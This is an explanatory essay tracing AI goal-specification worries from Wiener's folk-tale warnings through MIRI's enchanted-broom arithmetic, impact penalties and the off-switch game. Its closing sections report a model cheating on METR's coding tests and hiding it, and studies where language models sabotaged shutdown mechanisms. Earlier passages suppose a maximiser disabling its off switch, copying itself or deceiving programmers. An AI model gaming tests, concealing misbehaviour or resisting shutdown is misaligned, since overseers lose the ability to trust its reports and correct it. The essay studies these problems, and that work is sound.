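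The story still illustrates the possibility that somebody can get exactly what he asked for and be worse off, which was Wiener's concern, but it doesn't show that this is likely. The war game and the bottle factory do more to show that, because in both the harm follows from the goal. A factory that has to maximise output will overfill the warehouse if nobody stops it.

The third tale on Wiener's list, "The Fisherman and the Jinni" from the *Arabian Nights*, doesn't belong with the other two. A fisherman breaks the seal of Solomon on a jar and lets out a jinni, who announces that he is going to kill him. The jinni explains that he had at first meant to reward whoever freed him, but changed his mind as the ages passed and decided on murder. He grants no wish, so he can't grant one too literally. The explanation also warns the fisherman of the danger before it is too late, and the fisherman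 has a way to stop him.

In 1960 Wiener told only the part where the fisherman is in trouble. In 1964 he added the ending, in which the fisherman gets the jinni to show how such a large being could fit into such a small jar, puts the lid back on and lives happily ever after. The ending somewhat weakens the tale as a warning, because the fisherman uses flattery to regain control of a much stronger creature with a will of its own. If the tale bears on machines at all, it would be as a story about a purpose that changed while nobody was watching, but Wiener didn't use it that way.

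### Sorcery and simony

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures that Wiener gave in 1962 at Yale and at Royaumont, near Paris, on subjects where the study of control and communication touches on religion. The tales appear in its discussion of the relation between people and machines, one of the book's three main topics. Wiener gave them much more authority than he had in 1960, when he introduced the apprentice as a fable that we all know. He now wrote that the world's legends, myths and literature contain the "accumulated common sense of humanity", and that all of it teaches that sorcery is a danger in this life as well as a sin.

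Whether legends can support Wiener's argument is a separate question. Others at the time used the same stories more cautiously. Burck (1964) also opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. He presented them as signs that the idea of being overwhelmed by its own devices has haunted the human race since its beginnings. Burck's use of the stories requires only that people have had this fear, while Wiener's depends on the fear being justified.

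Wiener used "sorcery" to mean the use of great powers for base purposes. He compared it with simony, the buying and selling of church offices and the supernatural powers that go with them. The word comes from Simon Magus, who in the Bible tries to bargain with Saint Peter for the power to work miracles. Wiener sympathised with Simon's puzzlement when Peter turned him down, and compared it to that of an industrialist whose flattering offer for an invention is refused. He thought the modern form of the sin was to use automation for personal profit or to let loose a nuclear war.

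This complaint differs from the one in *Science*. The owner of the bottle factory makes a mistake, but the modern sorcerer may get exactly what he wants while other people suffer for it. Stating a purpose carefully does not help when the purpose is bad.

The two complaints are connected by a character Wiener called the gadget worshiper, who is impatient with human beings because nobody can depend on them. He surrounds himself with meek subordinates and delights in machines. Wiener compared machines to Čapek's robots and to the Slave of the Lamp in the *Arabian Nights*, who never asks for a day off and never reproves his master, "even to the extent of a questioning glance". But such a glance would have saved the father in "The Monkey's Paw", because a human servant told to get £200 by any means would have asked about the son. Wiener had made the same point about slavery in 1960. He called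 it self-contradictory as well as cruel, because slaveholders wanted slaves to be intelligent and also subservient, and nobody can be completely both.

Wiener suspected that the gadget worshiper also wanted to shift responsibility for terrible decisions onto a machine, though he admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to choose whom the others will eat first, and an officer gives some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. Wiener expected that whoever pushed the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience in much the same way. He offered little evidence that anybody was planning to involve machines in that decision, writing only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea.

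Wiener also retold the apprentice's story, this time naming Goethe. He was fond of the boy, whose laziness he called the true mother of invention. He compared the apprentice to the lad who was supposed to work a valve on one of Newcomen's early steam engines and tied a string so that the engine worked it for him. In Wiener's version the master gives the apprentice "a good wholesome scolding", but in Goethe's the master speaks only to the brooms. Wiener may have been thinking of Disney, or of how masters usually behave. He noticed that the rescue makes the story a poor fit for his argument, and he preferred "The Monkey's Paw", where no rescue comes.

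The golem of the title plays almost no part in Wiener's argument. He mentioned Rabbi Loew of Prague once, as a magician who escaped punishment by winning over the Emperor Rudolf. On the last page he called the machine the modern counterpart of the rabbi's golem and defended his title as no more than an author's normal liberty. He told no golem story, though the one about the forgotten Sabbath would have served him better than the jinni.

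### A handle in the car

Wiener ended his 1960 argument by calling for a correctly stated purpose. People can sometimes also avoid the danger by designing a machine so that they can intervene, since step 4 depends on nobody being able to. Wiener explored this approach in 1964, observing that we usually get what we want by comparing our progress with what we expected, and turning back if the two don't match. Danger comes from building that process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wrote that he would very much hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself with photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming.

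Translation was his most developed example. Somebody could test a translating machine by having it turn an English text into Danish, having an independent machine turn it back, and asking an English reader whether the result was recognisably the same. But Wiener didn't believe that linguists could write rules for good translation exact enough for a machine to apply, then or in the foreseeable future. He proposed that an expert translator should judge the machine's output and teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does. He wanted doctors to keep a similar role in medical diagnosis, because he expected a machine with a closed and permanent policy to cause many deaths sooner or later.

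When a human critic who understands the purpose checks a machine's results, nobody has to write the whole purpose down. This safeguard adds something to the argument that the tales lack. It works only if the critic can spot a mistake in time to intervene, and the machines that frightened Wiener most in 1960 were those that would act too fast for that. He also could not find a suitable critic for nuclear war, since nobody had ever fought one with atomic weapons on both sides.

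Engineers had another answer in fail-safe devices, which make breakdowns harmless. For example, a pump that breaks down by emptying itself is much better than one that explodes. Wiener thought the technique was legitimate and useful against a danger that engineers already understood, but worth very little against one that nobody had recognised. He warned that nothing marks such dangers as dangers. He concluded that fail-safe devices might be necessary to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody should treat them as enough.

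The stories give Wiener a little support. Elijah of Chełm could stop his golem as long as he could reach its forehead. Whoever put the means of stopping it there had not considered that a golem might be too tall to reach.

### "Not a genie"

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In extracts printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic" and has no will. Apart from malfunctions, he writes, everything that comes out of a machine was put in by someone. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argues that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

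Samuel was right that his program had no will, which is a useful correction for anyone who reads the tales as stories of revolt. Wiener encouraged that misreading by referring to Butler, slaves and a murderous jinni. But his argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will, and the bottle factory in his example bankrupts its owner without one.

A bigger problem for Samuel is that the machine he described is the kind Wiener feared. Its purposes are the ones the programmer specified in advance, and everything else it does follows from them by rule. The monkey's paw, as Wiener understood it, works the same way: it delivers what its owner specified and ignores whatever he left out. The trouble would start with the subsidiary intentions the machine derives from its given purposes. If the instruction is to win the war game, and the rules give no points for cities, then losing a city may follow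 correctly from the instruction, with every part of the result coming from what somebody put in.

Wiener addressed the objection in 1964 without attributing it to Samuel. He granted that in one sense the designer had built all the machine's intelligence into it, but he denied that the designer must therefore have foreseen its habits. If the designer had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he could have beaten the machine easily. Wiener pointed out that Samuel's machine, after a day or so of practice, had beaten Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period.

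This counter-evidence came from Samuel himself, who reported in the summary of his 1959 paper on the program that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He put the time needed at 8 or 10 hours, rather less than Wiener's figure. He had given the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might have something to do with the game. It had to find out how much each feature mattered, and even whether it was good or bad for the player. When it had finished, it contained information about checkers that Samuel had not put in, at least not in any form he could have read.

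So Samuel and Wiener were using "put in" differently. Samuel meant that the program's behaviour followed from its instructions and the games it played. Wiener meant that its programmer could not tell what would follow. Both claims are true, and accepting them doesn't require a belief in magic, but Wiener's is the one that matters to anybody responsible for the machine. Wiener was also willing to go some way towards Samuel's other unwelcome alternative, since he held that the machine learned by a method no different in principle from a human player's.

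Wiener did overrate Samuel's checkers program. He admitted that Samuel was no expert at the game and had won again after some further instruction and practice. Yet he also thought that the machine might approach master level with a few improvements, and that it had come close to destroying the interest of the game. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement for its day, but says that it never lived up to the claims made for it, and that Samuel's work gave the false impression that checkers was solved, after which researchers largely neglected the game for more than 25 years. A mediocre player that surprises its programmer is enough for step 1, but it is no evidence that a machine could surprise a general staff. Wiener connected the two mainly by noting that war, like checkers, is a contest without a complete theory.

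### Samuel looks back

Samuel did not change his mind. In the summary of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an article for social scientists, he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a more cheerful paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel approved of the paper and used it to attack Wiener's later views. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a draft dated 3 March 1981, he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

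This is a fair description of the years up to 1981. Computers had done a great deal of good, and no learning machine had started a war. But Wiener's warning applied only to machines that act quickly and irrevocably on a badly stated purpose, and Samuel's own account helps to explain why there had been few of them. He wrote that almost everybody in the early 1950s had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the real world, and the fully automatic factory still did not exist, so machines could do little harm even when their instructions were bad.

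In the revised comments he drafted the next day, Samuel (1981) wrote that computers now had a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain and that a single chip would soon carry a million components. He feared that Wiener's obsession would only have grown if Wiener had foreseen this. Samuel meant this as a remark about Wiener's temperament, but, perhaps without intending to, he had also supported the second step of Wiener's argument, that a machine can be faster than its operator. A speed advantage that large might have worried a calmer man too.

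The same drafts quote Wiener's 1952 paper, where he wrote that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and not those of an independent will. Samuel said this conclusion was still valid and complained that Wiener's followers were attacking the computer for man's failings. But the father who wishes for £200 is also undone by his own shortcoming. Apart from the word "merely", the 1952 sentence is consistent with everything Wiener wrote afterwards.

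## What does the enchanted broom show about giving a machine a goal?

Wiener told people to make sure that a machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. More than fifty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, wrote out a purpose for the broom and worked through what would follow. Yudkowsky (2016) took the broom from Disney's *Fantasia* and gave it a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University. Soares (2017) used the same example in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google.

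The broom in both talks runs a program that predicts how likely each available action is to leave the cauldron full, then takes the best one it can find. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so the expected score (the average over everything that might happen) is the probability of a full cauldron. A program that makes its expected score as high as it can is called a maximiser.

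The broom's goal looks harmless because it has only one pot to fill. By contrast, Isaac Asimov's fictional robots may not, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm, and a machine that followed this rule strictly would have to watch over everyone.

### What goes wrong with a full cauldron

Mickey cares about more than filling the cauldron. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of the Stanford talk, his real scoring also subtracts 10 points for a flooded workshop and at least 1,000 for a death, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, and includes indefinitely many other terms. Suppose the broom can either stop at the brim, which leaves a 0.9999 probability that the cauldron is full, since it might have a slow leak, or keep pouring, which raises the probability to 0.99999 and floods the workshop. To Mickey, the first plan is worth 0.9999 and the second about −9. The broom's scoring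 gives floods no weight, so any increase in the probability of a full cauldron is enough to justify one. It rates the second plan 0.00009 higher, and the broom floods the workshop.

A weaker broom would have done no harm with the same objective. Yudkowsky points out that if it could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, both its score and Mickey's would be highest with the cauldron full. What the objective leaves out starts to matter when the machine has more options. A successful test on a weak machine therefore doesn't show that the objective is safe for a strong one.

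The broom also keeps pouring after the cauldron is full. If each bucket removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt that the cauldron is full, the fifth raises the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999, and the tenth adds less than a billionth. The probability never quite reaches 1, and the objective has no penalty for effort, so even these tiny gains make every bucket worth carrying. Soares imagines the broom continuing in case there is a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. He stresses that it does not earn a point per bucket. Its score can never exceed 1, and the goal becomes open-ended only because the program has to maximize the expected score.

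Suppose the broom is halfway through the job, and there is one chance in ten that Mickey will switch it off and leave the cauldron half empty. Without interference it would succeed with probability 0.9999. With a working switch, its expected score is nine-tenths of that, or about 0.9. Disabling the switch would therefore gain it about 0.1, more than a thousand times what it gains from the fifth bucket. The objective doesn't include survival, but switching the broom off makes a full cauldron less likely, and that alone gives a maximiser reason to prevent it. The older tales lack this resistance to being stopped. Soares adds that a capable system might resist by copying itself to the internet or by tricking its programmers into thinking it safer than it is.

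Extra brooms help in the same way. If each broom has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down before the cauldron is full, and the breakdowns are independent, two brooms will both fail only once in 10,000 times, and three will all fail only once in a million. Extra brooms also make it harder for Mickey to stop the work, because he has to stop all of them. A maximiser would build them even if it had no drive to reproduce, because each one makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron will be filled.

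### A new story with the old scenery

Goethe's broom repeats an action and doesn't maximise anything. It lets the apprentice split it in two with a hatchet, whereas a maximiser would have got out of the way, because being destroyed would stop it filling the bath. Disney's broom doesn't plan to multiply either, since Mickey causes that by chopping it up with an axe. Yudkowsky's version keeps the image of many brooms but has the broom build the others itself.

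Two different programs could produce the scene in the film. The first repeats "fetch a bucket, pour it out" and has no instruction to stop. The second searches for whatever actions make a full cauldron most probable. For the first hour, an observer could not tell them apart. If the well ran dry, the first program would keep lowering its bucket, while the second would look for a river. A programmer could fix the first program by adding one line that ends the loop when the cauldron is full. That line would not fix the second program, whose score already stops rising when the cauldron is full, but which keeps pouring to raise the probability that it is full.

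An audience that knows *Fantasia* will recognise a simpler fault, the endless loop, than the one the speaker is describing. A sceptic can fairly reply that programmers have always dealt with endless loops, and nothing in the film rebuts this. The rebuttal has to come from the objective and the arithmetic, which would be the same if the machine were filling a skip with gravel. Yudkowsky half admits this. After mentioning *Fantasia*, he says that arguing from fictional evidence is a fallacy, but that the flood is still quite plausible given the objective. Soares is less guarded and calls the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

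In return, they got a dangerous machine that hates nobody. Soares once made fun of news articles that illustrated AI with pictures of the Terminator, and in an interview with Nautilus he recommended the *Fantasia* broom as a much better illustration. His broom never rebels against its program, and in this respect at least his version matches Goethe's.

The arithmetic works only for a maximiser, and Yudkowsky argues that advanced systems will behave like one. Somebody who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying to travel in a circle. An agent good enough to avoid such waste will act as if it had consistent preferences and a score to maximise. This is a good argument for consistency, but a broom that prefers to stop at the brim and lean against the wall is also consistent, and nobody could exploit it for money in this way. The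 cauldron example also requires that the machine's preferences leave out the state of the floor, and that it search very hard for ways to satisfy them. Whether trained systems meet either condition is a matter for experiment.

### The wish machine

Yudkowsky had made the point about omitted values nine years earlier in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), using a machine that isn't an AI. The reader is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. He has an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The pump doesn't think or take requests in English, so he holds up his mother's photograph and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

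The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it steers away from any future in which its owner presses that button. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him. The designers wanted a pump that its owner wouldn't regret using, but they specified only that he wouldn't press the button.

Even if he had ruled out explosions, his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He also wants her not to be burned or terrified, and he would like the dog to survive, but not if that means she dies. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie fails even when its goal is an entire moral theory rather than an errand like the one given to the pump.

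However, whether the pump causes an explosion depends on how strongly the owner sets it to favour some outcomes over others. In an example from the essay, the pump resets time 99 per cent of the time after heads and 1 per cent after tails, which makes tails 99 times as likely as heads. The pump multiplies the ordinary odds. Suppose firefighters would bring the mother out in one future in a hundred, and an explosion would throw her out in one in a million. A pump that accepted any future in which she was outside within twenty minutes would produce 10,000 rescues by firefighters for every explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the owner sets the pump to favour distance heavily enough to overcome those odds, or demands something no firefighter could do, such as moving her a hundred metres in five seconds. She might still fall from a window, but the danger from what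 the owner left out of the goal depends a good deal on how strongly the machine favours the outcomes he specified.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, objecting that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that a superintelligent machine couldn't understand human values. He says it concerns how much a machine would have to *want*, not what it could understand or predict. Soares draws the same distinction. A system may learn a great deal about what people mean, and use it to predict them, without changing its objective. A really clever genie would probably know what we meant, as people often reply, but that knowledge wouldn't change the broom's objective, which would still give a full cauldron a score of 1.

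### Paperclips and gold

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) introduced a machine that makes paperclips. He first uses it to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal as hard as it could. Later in the paper, a mistake by well-meaning programmers produces such a machine, which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

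The paperclip machine predictably never stops, because there is always another paperclip to make. The broom is more instructive because its score has a maximum and it carries on anyway. Both examples make people ask why something so clever would keep doing such a silly job. Bostrom answers that a machine evaluates any change of goal by its current goal, so the paperclip machine would reject a switch to poetry because it would result in fewer paperclips. Soares adds that a program can search forever for better ways to fill a cauldron without getting bored, unless someone has programmed it to tire.

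Bostrom ended the paper by concluding that the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, although some people cite his paperclips as a reason not to build one. He warned that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. But he also expected that somebody would build one sooner or later if it was possible, and that it could help to prevent other catastrophes.

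Stuart Russell's favourite example is King Midas. In slides on MIRI's website, he put Midas beside Wiener's 1960 warning, though Wiener had illustrated it with the enchanted broom and the monkey's paw. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, gives a domestic example alongside Russell's comparison. Someone who has forgotten to buy meat asks a household robot for a tasty, high-protein dinner, and the robot cooks the cat.

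Russell (2014) states the general principle in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises something that depends on many variables, but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The broom floods the workshop for the same reason. Its objective gives no value to a dry floor, so it will accept any amount of flooding for even a slightly fuller cauldron. The result is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which Russell calls essentially the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas.

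That fits Midas, whose wish made no exception for food. But the golden touch doesn't optimise anything. It doesn't seek out more things to touch, or resist when the god lets him wash it away. His story therefore illustrates an omission, but not endless effort or resistance to being switched off. Goethe's apprentice fits less well, because his trouble comes mainly from forgetting the word that stops the broom. The cartoon broom fits Russell's sentence best, but only in MIRI's rewritten version of the story.

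### Telling the broom not to try too hard

The broom already has a limited goal, so its effort needs a limit too. Soares calls the problem of specifying this limit "mild optimization", which he says means "don't try too hard" in ordinary words.

The goal is easier to state in ordinary words than in a program. Suppose Mickey subtracts 0.001 points from the broom's score for every bucket. By the arithmetic above, the third bucket adds 0.009 to the probability and the fourth only 0.0009, so the broom stops after three, with the probability at 0.999. This works as long as buckets are its only option. A broom that could divert the river would do so to avoid the penalty for using buckets.

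Mickey could instead tell the broom to accept any plan with at least a 0.99 probability of success. The broom would no longer have a reason to go to extremes, but it would have no reason to avoid them either, because flooding the workshop or building a hundred more brooms would also meet the standard.

A more promising idea is to keep the machine's actions close to what people ordinarily do, as with an Outcome Pump on a gentle setting. Ordinary ways of filling a cauldron rarely cause floods. But people want a very capable machine partly for plans that nobody would ordinarily think of, and this remedy rules most of them out. Soares also warns that a large system with a modest overall goal can still contain a part that maximises something else, such as the efficient use of memory.

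### Charging for side effects

Another proposal is to subtract a penalty for impact, so that the broom scores 1 minus its impact on the world if the cauldron is full, and 0 minus its impact if it isn't. This requires a definition of impact, and Yudkowsky first tries counting the things that an action disturbs. That seems to work while the machine has a simple picture of the world, but once the picture includes gravity, moving anything pulls on everything else. (Yudkowsky estimated that his hand was accelerating the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared.) Every action then carries the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which one the machine chooses.

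He next tries penalizing the machine according to how far everything ends up from where it would have been if the machine had done nothing. A machine that cures cancer could then lower its penalty by making sure the patients died anyway, keeping the number of deaths unchanged. In a chaotic system such as the weather, even a slight disturbance eventually changes everything, so rearranging the atmosphere to serve the machine's goal would add little to the penalty. The machine would also have a reason to trick people into thinking it had done nothing.

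Even with a good measure of impact, Mickey has to decide how large the penalty should be. If the penalty for unavoidable splashes is more than 1 point, the best plan is to leave the cauldron empty. If the penalty for a flood is less than 0.00009 points, the broom will still cause one. To set the penalty correctly, Mickey has to know how much a flood matters compared with a full cauldron, which is the kind of judgement he was supposed to avoid by using a penalty.

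MIRI also tried to write the off switch into the objective, so that pressing it changes the broom's goal from filling the cauldron to suspending itself safely. If the broom can fill the cauldron with probability 0.9 and suspend itself with probability 0.99, it scores higher when the switch is pressed, so it has a reason to provoke Mickey into pressing it. If suspension is the harder task, it has a reason to keep him away from the switch. The researchers therefore added a correction that makes the two scores equal, here by subtracting 0.09 from the score for suspension.

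The corrected broom gains nothing by pressing the button or by guarding it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares explains that the formula gives the same result as if the probability of anyone pressing the button were zero. The system would approve an update that deleted the button as useless code, or build helpers that ignored it. In 2016, Yudkowsky described the problem as still open.

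### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a way to give a machine its own reason to keep its off switch. In the game, a robot tries to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human, and the human knows which.

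- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, the human allows the good plan and vetoes the bad one, so the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The robot does best by waiting. Disabling the switch would lower its own score by 5 points, because the veto protects something it is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the plan could turn out well or badly.

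This result depends on the robot being able to learn more, as well as on its uncertainty. A robot that could learn nothing more might as well treat the plan as worth its average, 0, and behave as if it were certain. Russell (2022) observes in *If We Succeed* that this shortcut is invalid when further evidence about the objective can arrive, and here the human's decision provides that evidence. A switch that lightning might trip gives the robot no reason to wait, because whether lightning strikes doesn't depend on whether the plan is bad.

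Human beings make mistakes, though. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its plan is good. Acting at once is worth 8, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9. If the human misjudges good and bad plans alike one time in five, waiting is worth only 7, so the robot does better by ignoring her. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers only if her error rate is below its own chance of being wrong, which here is 10 per cent. The robot in the first example was wrong half the time, so it had reason to consult anyone who was right more than half the time.

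Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as finely balanced, with the robot losing its incentive to let itself be switched off when it is too certain and knows that the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a human who communicates her preferences to the robot. If her rationality is limited, a robot with no uncertainty disables the switch.

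Russell sometimes claims more than the theorem supports. He writes, in a passage from his book that AI and Faith reproduces, that a machine uncertain about its objective will defer to humans and allow itself to be switched off. The theorem gives the machine a reason to defer to people who are better judges than it is. That reason weakens as the machine grows more confident, and Russell worries most about machines that decide better than people do.

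In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. But in the paper's calculations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

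Waiting has no penalty in the game either. A robot that is 50 per cent sure should accept a penalty of up to 5 points for waiting, but one that is 90 per cent sure should wait only if the penalty is less than 1 point. This is again Wiener's difficulty with machines that work much faster than their owners. The game also assumes that the human is paying attention, but Mickey is asleep by the time a broom built on this principle would reach the brim and ask whether to continue.

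All this assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. To build such a robot, somebody has to program a machine to work out what people want by observing what they do. Russell himself lists the obstacles. A machine that took every human action as rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. People's preferences change, and a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. It would also usually have more than one person to please. Soares also warns that a machine that has learned the wrong idea of what people want has no reason to correct it, because it can succeed by its own standard. It does have a reason to correct false beliefs about the world, because they tend to make it fail at its task.

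## Do present AI systems behave like the broom?

The broom in the cauldron example floods the workshop because the state of the floor doesn't affect its score. Many people's first reaction is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could not be so dense. Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, argued for this view in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to an imaginary machine that is told to make people as happy as possible and puts everybody on a drip. Loosemore criticized, among others, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote that almost any easy instruction to such a machine leads to some variation on the sorcerer's apprentice, by which Marcus meant a genie that grants what we ask for.

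Loosemore argued that a machine nobody could stop would have to know a great deal, including that its own reasoning can go wrong because its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date, and its designers make mistakes. Suppose the programmers tell it that the dopamine drip is one of those mistakes. The story works only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. It would then be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing they are fallible, a contradiction Loosemore thought no coherent intelligence could tolerate. He expected such a machine to redesign itself to take more account of context, and so to become safe.

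In 2013, Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of this objection by distinguishing between understanding a wish and being motivated to fulfil it, as Yudkowsky and Soares also do. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply that takes its title from one of Loosemore's headings, applies the distinction to the drip. The machine would listen to the protests, understand them and revise its beliefs about what its programmers want, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want the same thing.

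I think this disposes of the contradiction.

A machine can doubt all its beliefs and still have no reason to doubt its goal, because a goal is not a claim about the world.

Loosemore made a better point when he suggested that programmers could add a part that compares the machine's plans with their stated intentions. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains, and Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with them first would rewire them before asking. The answer depends on what the programmers wrote. Rewiring helps the machine meet its goal if approval is one more quantity to maximise, but not if the machine must follow a rule to ask first and accept the answer. Bensinger's reply still applies to the rule, because somebody has to get it right at the start, when the machine is too simple to help. A later version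 could help, but its goals may give it no reason to, as with Bostrom's paperclip machine.

### Machines that have read what people write

Loosemore and Bensinger were both arguing about machines that did not yet exist, and present systems fit neither description very well. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which is hard to do without learning what people usually mean. They then train it to give responses that people approve of. If a user asks for a quick, high-protein dinner, the system will not suggest cooking the user's cat. The user makes the request in ordinary language, and the system usually infers what the user left out.

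Loosemore criticized the idea of a machine that keeps its goals as explicit statements and its knowledge as logical propositions, and he pointed out that nobody had come close to building one with general intelligence. He favored systems of many simple interacting parts, with motives that would be spread through the whole system and respond to context. Language models are closer to those systems than to the machine he criticized. Programmers wrote the goal of Bensinger's genie in code, but nobody writes a language model's goals that way.

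The change also affects how good a machine's motives need to be. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers need a system that follows instructions in safe ways, not one whose long-term aims would stay safe however hard it pursued them. Requiring only safe instruction-following leaves more room for error.

But developers also train models on tasks that are scored automatically, for example by whether a program passes its tests, and this training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. A model can therefore infer what the user wants and still do something else that tends to score well. Bensinger's distinction between knowing what people want and being motivated to do it still applies, even though the model has no formula to obey.

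### Cheating on the test

In June 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR works this out by setting the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to find the hidden tests or the expected answer, and METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

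| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR considered none of the figures robust. Excluding the cheating left no data on several of the informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

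This is specification gaming on a scale that spoils the measurement, but it differs from what happens in "The Monkey's Paw", where the paw grants each wish as worded. A model that uses a forbidden strategy breaks the letter of its instructions as well as the spirit, and satisfies only the score. The father in the story makes one wish at a time, whereas a model trained on scores has something like two to deal with, the request and the habit of scoring well that it acquired in training, and the habit can override the request.

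METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, which makes misunderstanding a poor explanation for all of this. A system that hides what it has done has presumably registered that somebody would object. Still, METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test.

METR took some comfort from the results. The bad behaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had caught incidents of its own and shared them, which suggested to METR that the company would also detect something worse. It said it could become more worried about a future model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

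### Being switched off before the job is done

The cauldron broom guards its off switch because switching it off would make a full cauldron less likely. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) looked for similar behaviour in thirteen language models. They ran more than 100,000 trials, giving the models a simple task along with a mechanism that would shut them down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly instructed not to interfere.

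The results varied greatly by model and by wording. Oddly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) than when it came from the user.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers had already questioned what earlier results of this kind meant. In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems and was told partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. When the researchers warned it in advance and told it to comply, it complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. When they also told it that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, it complied every time, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording worked on two OpenAI models.

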